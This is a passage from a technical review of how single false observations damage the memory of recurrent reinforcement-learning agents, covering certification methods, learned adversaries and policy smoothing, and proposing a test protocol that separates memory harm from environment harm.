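Unlike Zhang, Xiang and Chen's test on their robot, standard robustness tests don't separate the harm of a false memory from the harm the agent has already done by acting on it. Some hold the memory at its clean value, so a false memory never arises. Others perturb the observation at every step, so no one can trace a failure to a single observation.

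Two methods account for effects that appear after the perturbed time step. Policy smoothing bounds the total reward of an episode, and unrolled verification follows every memory state that a perturbation could produce. Both can handle recurrent policies, but long episodes weaken their guarantees or increase the computation they need.

### Keeping the current action unchanged

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to pass the per-step test. They added a penalty, the *state-adversarial regulariser*, to the usual training objective. For an agent with action values $Q$, the penalty is

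$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action for the true observation $s$, $\hat s$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $s$, and $c$ is a small margin. Suppose the best action scores 5 and the runner-up 3 on the true observation, but they score 4.2 and 4.0 on the worst perturbed one. With $c=1$, this observation contributes −0.2, and training can lower that to −1 by widening the gap between the two actions under perturbation.

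The penalty applies to changes in the current action, not in memory. For the constructed T-maze agent, the penalty is already at its minimum at every step for any margin up to 1, so training with it would give the agent no incentive to protect its memory of the hint.

Zhang and colleagues also computed bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every allowed perturbation. The *action certification rate* is the share of steps at which these bounds prove that the action can't change. The table gives results for agents trained with the penalty and such bounds, when each pixel could change by at most one brightness level.

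| Game | Certified steps | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

In RoadRunner, more than half the steps had no certificate, yet the attack did no measurable harm. The constructed T-maze agent would have a certificate at every step and still lose all its reward to one false hint. For a memoryless agent, certifying every step does guarantee the score, but only from the starting conditions the experimenter tested.

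The guarantee is hard to extend once some steps lack a certificate. If $n$ uncertified steps each allow $m$ actions, the experimenter may have to check $m^n$ runs. Suppose each uncertified step allows two actions. At BankHeist's rate, a 1,000-step episode would have 16 such steps and up to 65,536 runs to check. At RoadRunner's rate, it would have 525 such steps and up to about $10^{158}$ runs.

RADIAL, the training method of Oikarinen and colleagues, minimises an upper bound on the training loss under perturbation. Wu and colleagues compared it with eight other training methods by measuring how large a perturbation must be before the current action can change. They first smooth the agent by averaging each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation. If $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the action can't change under any perturbation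 smaller than

$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde Q_2)\Big).$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this *certified radius* is about $0.29\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius if the averages stay the same, but more noise tends to bring them closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task.

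RADIAL agents had the largest radii in Freeway, and agents trained with the state-adversarial regulariser had the largest in Pong. In Pong, the radius rose and fell regularly during play. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could concentrate on the vulnerable moments, but for a recurrent agent, choosing those moments by radius can select the wrong ones. In the T-maze, the agent prefers "forward" by such a wide margin at step 0 that the radius there would be among the largest of the episode, even though a false hint does harm only at that step.

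In deterministic environments, Wu and colleagues also use these radii to compute a guaranteed minimum return. Wherever the perturbation limit exceeds the radius, their search tries every action that becomes possible and follows each branch to the end, and the lowest return found is the guaranteed minimum. For the most robust agents, this minimum often equaled the return measured under attack, but in Pong it was above zero only for small perturbations.

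Branching over actions isn't enough for a recurrent policy, because perturbations that cause the same action can leave infinitely many different memories to follow.

### A learned adversary against LSTM policies

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked LSTM policies over whole episodes and measured the return. They trained a second network, the adversary, to perturb every observation within a fixed limit. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it can learn perturbations that reduce the agent's reward only slightly now but more later. It doesn't need access to the agent's network.

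The proof that the best learned adversary does the greatest possible harm to a fixed policy assumes that the policy has no memory. Against an LSTM policy, the worst perturbation can also depend on the policy's hidden state. The adversary was therefore given its own LSTM, which might partly infer that state from its past observations. In four of the twelve comparisons with LSTM agents, an older attack did more harm than the learned adversary, so the learned adversary was evidently not always the worst possible.

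The tests used four simulated robots, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes. For each type of agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 copies and reported the one with median robustness. They ran six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately trained adversaries, and used the result of the most harmful attack. The table shows the returns of LSTM agents with ordinary training.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise at every step | Strongest attack |
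|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,060 | 2,410 | 784 |
| Walker2d | 2,785 | 2,578 | 1,259 |
| Ant | 5,696 | 5,475 | −513 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,609 | 5,395 | −886 |

Random noise reduced these agents' return by 4% to 21%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 55% to more than 100%. The next table compares returns under the strongest attack by policy and type of training.

| Robot | Memoryless, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Memoryless, trained with adversary | LSTM, trained with adversary | LSTM, trained with adversary and regulariser |
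|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

With ordinary training, memory helped little. The LSTM agents did slightly better than the memoryless ones on three robots and worse on HalfCheetah. When training included an adversary, the LSTM agents did better on all four. Combining the adversary with the regulariser, which penalises changes in the current action, worked best, so such a penalty can still help a recurrent agent under continuous attack.

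However, attacking the agent at every step doesn't isolate the effect of one perturbation. The return on HalfCheetah could have fallen from 5,609 to −886 because each perturbation immediately causes a slightly wrong movement, or because early perturbations leave a false memory that later ones only have to maintain. The total return combines both effects, so it can't be used to separate them.

### One budget for the whole episode

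Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total reward without requiring any single action to stay the same. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode and can divide it between steps:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2}\;\le\; B.$$

A single perturbed observation of size $B$ is one way to spend the budget, whenever it comes.

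The agent adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting on it. Suppose that, without an attacker, it reaches some target return with probability $p$. Under attack, it still reaches that target with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $p=0.99$, the guarantee is 91% when $B$ equals $\sigma$, 63% when it is twice $\sigma$ and 25% when it is three times $\sigma$.

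The proof relies on noise to hide the attack. If the noise is large compared with the perturbation, the observations the agent acts on look much the same with and without an attacker, so the distribution of returns can't change much either. The proof also covers attackers who choose each perturbation after seeing the agent's earlier actions.

Kumar and colleagues treat the agent and the environment as one system whose next step may depend on everything before it. Their guarantee therefore covers LSTM and GRU policies, although their experiments used agents that took single observations or stacks of recent frames. The attacker could change each frame only once, when it arrived, and the changed frame then stayed in the stack.

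In CartPole, an undefended agent with five stacked frames was much more vulnerable than one with a single frame. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to its larger input. Another possible reason is that each perturbation influenced five decisions instead of one, so even a five-step memory may have increased the damage an attacker could do with the same perturbation budget.

In the proof's worst case, the attacker spends the whole budget at the first step. This case is a mathematical device and isn't evidence that early attacks do more harm in real tasks, but it describes the T-maze exactly. Suppose the constructed agent adds noise with $\sigma=0.5$ to its hint, and the attacker also changes only the hint.

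| Size of the change at step 0 | Correct turns with smoothing | Guaranteed minimum | Correct turns without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0% |

The guarantee correctly drops to almost nothing for a false hint of size 2, which every per-step test missed. But smoothing makes this agent worse for changes below 1, because the noise that makes the guarantee possible sometimes reverses the hint.

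The formula does not contain the episode length, but length matters if the attacker can make a change of size $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, because the total budget is then $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Wu and colleagues state a similar bound on the median return for memoryless policies. The next table applies this bound to changes of $0.1\sigma$. An entry of 16th percentile, for example, means that the median return under attack is at least as high as the 16th percentile of the return without an attack.

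| Episode length | Every step perturbed | One step perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46th percentile | 46th percentile |
| 100 | 16th percentile | 46th percentile |
| 400 | 2nd percentile | 46th percentile |
| 1,000 | 0.08th percentile | 46th percentile |

A guarantee against one bad observation can therefore remain useful in long episodes where a guarantee against continuous attack has become almost worthless.

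The guarantee can still be much too pessimistic when an episode consists of nearly separate parts. Kumar and colleagues got useful bounds for a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically about 100 steps, but not for the full game to 21 points. The proof must cover environments in which one perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas in Pong a lost point hardly affects the next one. To lower the average over many rounds, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of their number, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

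Covering large faults would also take so much noise that the agent could see almost nothing. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one brightness level is a change of size 0.33. Static like that in the POPGym Arcade replays, with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, would have a size of about 84 on the same image.

Estimating $p$ takes many episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 per environment to get bounds with 95% confidence. At their reported speeds, those runs take over an hour for one-round Pong and more than ten hours for the full game. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the smoothed policy but computes the bound on average return directly by optimisation.

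### Following every possible memory

Unrolled verification treats the repeated updates of a recurrent network as the layers of one long network. It keeps track of the whole set of hidden states that a perturbation could have produced. For one perturbation at step $k$, the sets are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal H_k &= \{f(h_{k-1},\,o_k+\delta) : \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\},\\
\mathcal H_t &= \{f(h,\,o_t) : h\in\mathcal H_{t-1}\}\quad\text{for } t>k.
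\end{aligned}
$$

If no allowed perturbation changes the action at step $k$, and every hidden state in each later set leads to the clean action, the agent takes the same actions as in the clean run until the end. The environment then also follows the clean run, so the recorded observations remain correct. This restores the induction argument for recurrent policies. In the constructed T-maze, unrolling proves that the agent is safe if the hint changes by less than 1, but gives no guarantee for changes of 1 or more.

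In a real network, the exact set of hidden states quickly becomes too complicated to compute. A verifier replaces it with a simpler set that is certain to contain it, such as a range for each number in the memory. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that propagating such ranges takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, but gives very loose bounds. Tighter methods can be orders of magnitude slower.

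The verifier's ranges become looser over an episode. If a memory of two numbers rotates by 45 degrees at every step, a disturbance stays the same size, but the ranges that contain it grow by a factor of about 1.41 per step because they don't capture how the two numbers vary together. After 20 steps, the ranges are 1,024 times as wide as at the start, and the verifier can no longer rule out a changed action, even if none can occur.

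A memory is easier to verify when disturbances to it shrink over time. For the two-valued cell $c_t=\tanh(2c_{t-1})$, a range from 0.3 to 0.96 shrinks in four steps to one less than 0.01 wide, so the verifier can prove that the cell recovers. A range from −0.1 to 0.96 never shrinks to one stable value because it includes values on both sides of zero. Verification would therefore detect a failure to recover that can't be seen from a negative Lyapunov exponent.

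LSTMs are harder to analyse than this cell because each update multiplies uncertain gate values by uncertain cell contents. Convex relaxations, a common way to get guaranteed bounds, take a lot of computation for LSTMs. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoided them when they added the regulariser to their LSTM agents in 2021. They used a two-step search for a harmful perturbation instead, which gives no guarantee.

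The computation needed for unrolling also depends on how many steps the attacker can choose from. In a 1,000-step episode, checking a perturbation at each step separately takes 500,500 memory updates. A single pass that allows a perturbation at every step covers all of those cases, but its ranges are wider, so it may fail to prove anything.

If some action might change, the verifier also has to follow each possible action through the environment, tracking separate observations and a separate set of memories for each. The number of branches can grow exponentially, as it does for memoryless agents. The method therefore works best when a policy should keep its actions exactly the same. A robot with continuous joint movements almost always changes its action slightly, so the verifier also needs bounds on how the robot's body will respond.

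### A test for one bad observation

An experiment can test agents and faults that are too difficult to verify. The following protocol is a proposal based partly on methods that researchers have used separately.

1. Record a clean run and save the environment state, hidden state and random numbers at every step.
2. Change the observation at one step, $k$, by a chosen amount.
3. Continue the closed-loop run to the end of the episode with true observations and the same random numbers.
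4. Feed the clean recording to the agent again with the same change, as an open-loop replay.
5. Repeat this for other steps, sizes and starting states, and with random noise of the same size at the same steps.

The experimenter measures the lost return, $\Delta G = G_{\text{clean}}-G_{\text{perturbed}}$, and the persistence time. If $D_t$ is the difference between the two runs' action probabilities or values at step $t$, the persistence time is

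$$\tau=\max\{\,j : D_{k+j}>\eta\,\},$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold for differences large enough to matter. The formula uses the last such difference, so it includes delayed effects. If the difference is still above the threshold when the run ends, the result is a minimum.

A walking robot can stay out of step with the clean run and still walk well, so a long persistence time in a closed-loop run doesn't always mean failure. The lost return distinguishes harmless persistence from failure.

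The protocol also needs perturbations chosen to reduce the return of the whole episode, because one chosen to change the current action would miss the T-maze failure. A learned adversary like that of Zhang and colleagues could search for such perturbations if it were limited to one per episode. Unlike the antagonist of Sun and colleagues, this adversary would choose the change to the observation directly and would not need to cause a wrong action immediately.

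With enough attempts, an experimenter will find some steps that look harmful by chance. The experimenter should therefore search for the worst step and perturbation using one group of starting states, then measure the effect on another. Comparing that perturbation with random noise at the same step shows how much its exact form matters. Random noise at random steps gives a better estimate of the risk from accidental faults. If 300 such trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

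A thorough sweep is feasible in a fast simulator. Testing five sizes of both crafted and random perturbations at every step of a 1,000-step episode, with three perturbed runs per case to separate the routes, takes 30,000 runs. These total about 15 million steps if each run resumes from the state saved at its perturbed step. For 100 starting states, POPGym Arcade could simulate the resulting 1.5 billion steps in about two and a half minutes at its fastest reported rate, though running the agents would take longer. In a slow simulator, the experimenter could test every twentieth step first and then test more steps around the harmful ones.

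A test for delayed failures could use the code Ni and colleagues have released for LSTM and GRU agents on partially observable tasks. In the earlier implementations they surveyed, some researchers trained agents on sequences of at most five steps and others on whole episodes. Training length may affect how long an agent keeps an error, so it is worth recording, and a fair comparison of LSTMs and GRUs would hold it constant.

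The tests should include both tasks where a cue appears only once and games where the current frame shows everything the agent needs. In those games the agent doesn't need to remember earlier frames, so a lasting error is a learned weakness.

### Separating the memory from the environment

Restoring the clean hidden state immediately after the perturbed step, without changing the environment, stops the disturbed memory from affecting later actions. The reverse control restores the environment to its clean state and keeps the disturbed hidden state.

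Both controls are simpler to run when only one step is perturbed, because the observation at that step can affect the environment only through the action. The experimenter can therefore choose separately which observation enters the memory and which action the agent carries out. Let $a$ be the action after the true observation and $a'$ the action after the false one.

| Run | Observation that enters the memory at step $k$ | Action carried out at step $k$ |
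|---|---|---|
| Clean | true | $a$ |
| Environment only | true | $a'$ |
| Memory only | false | $a$ |
| Both | false | $a'$ |

All four runs continue with true observations and closed-loop control. In the T-maze, the false hint doesn't change the first action, so the environment-only run loses nothing, while the memory-only run loses about 1.0, the same as the run with both. For a memoryless van that steers left because of glare, the memory-only run loses nothing, and the environment-only run loses as much as the run with both.

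The two losses need not add up to the total. A slightly wrong memory and a small shift to the left might each be harmless alone but together send the van into the kerb. Or either error alone could cause the crash, in which case each control run shows the full loss. Reporting all four returns avoids having to split the harm between the two errors.

If the network also takes its previous action as an input, the experimenter should run the test once with $a$ and once with $a'$ as that input at the next step.

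Restoring the hidden state later can show when the damage becomes irreversible. By then, the hidden state from the clean run may no longer fit the situation, because the agent may have moved differently. The experimenter can instead keep a second copy of the memory that receives only true observations, as in the test suggested for Dreamer agents, and switch the agent to it after 1, 5, 20 or 50 steps. In the T-maze, switching at any point before the final turn rescues the episode. For a robot that has begun to fall, switching after five steps may be too late, even if the false memory would have lasted much longer.

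### What researchers have done and what is proposed

Researchers have already used most of the components, but often on other kinds of agents or with many perturbations.

| Component | Published precedent | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbed step in a closed-loop run | Sun and colleagues did this in TORCS and Hopper. Yang and colleagues did it with LSTM agents and a planted trigger. | Apply it to LSTM and GRU agents without a backdoor, at every step |
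| Timing and size | ARB4WM attacked parts of an episode, or every few frames, at several limits. | Vary both for a single perturbation |
| Persistence time | Wang, He and colleagues replayed one noisy frame through an LRU agent for 100 steps. | Measure it together with lost return |
| Random-noise baseline | Zhang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues applied noise at every step or nearly every step. | Match the noise to one step and one size |
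| Clean memory, changed environment | Zhang, Xiang and Chen restored part of a robot's memory bank after it had acted on a false one. | Restore an LSTM or GRU hidden state after one bad observation |
| False memory, unchanged environment | Yang and colleagues edited LSTM units, and Zhang, Xiang and Chen inserted another run's memory. | Use the memory that a real perturbation produced |

Before applying the procedure to trained networks, researchers can test it on two agents for which the correct result is known. For the constructed T-maze agent, it should find a failure that starts 70 steps after the false hint and comes entirely from memory. For an agent that uses only the current observation, the memory-only run should be identical to the clean run.
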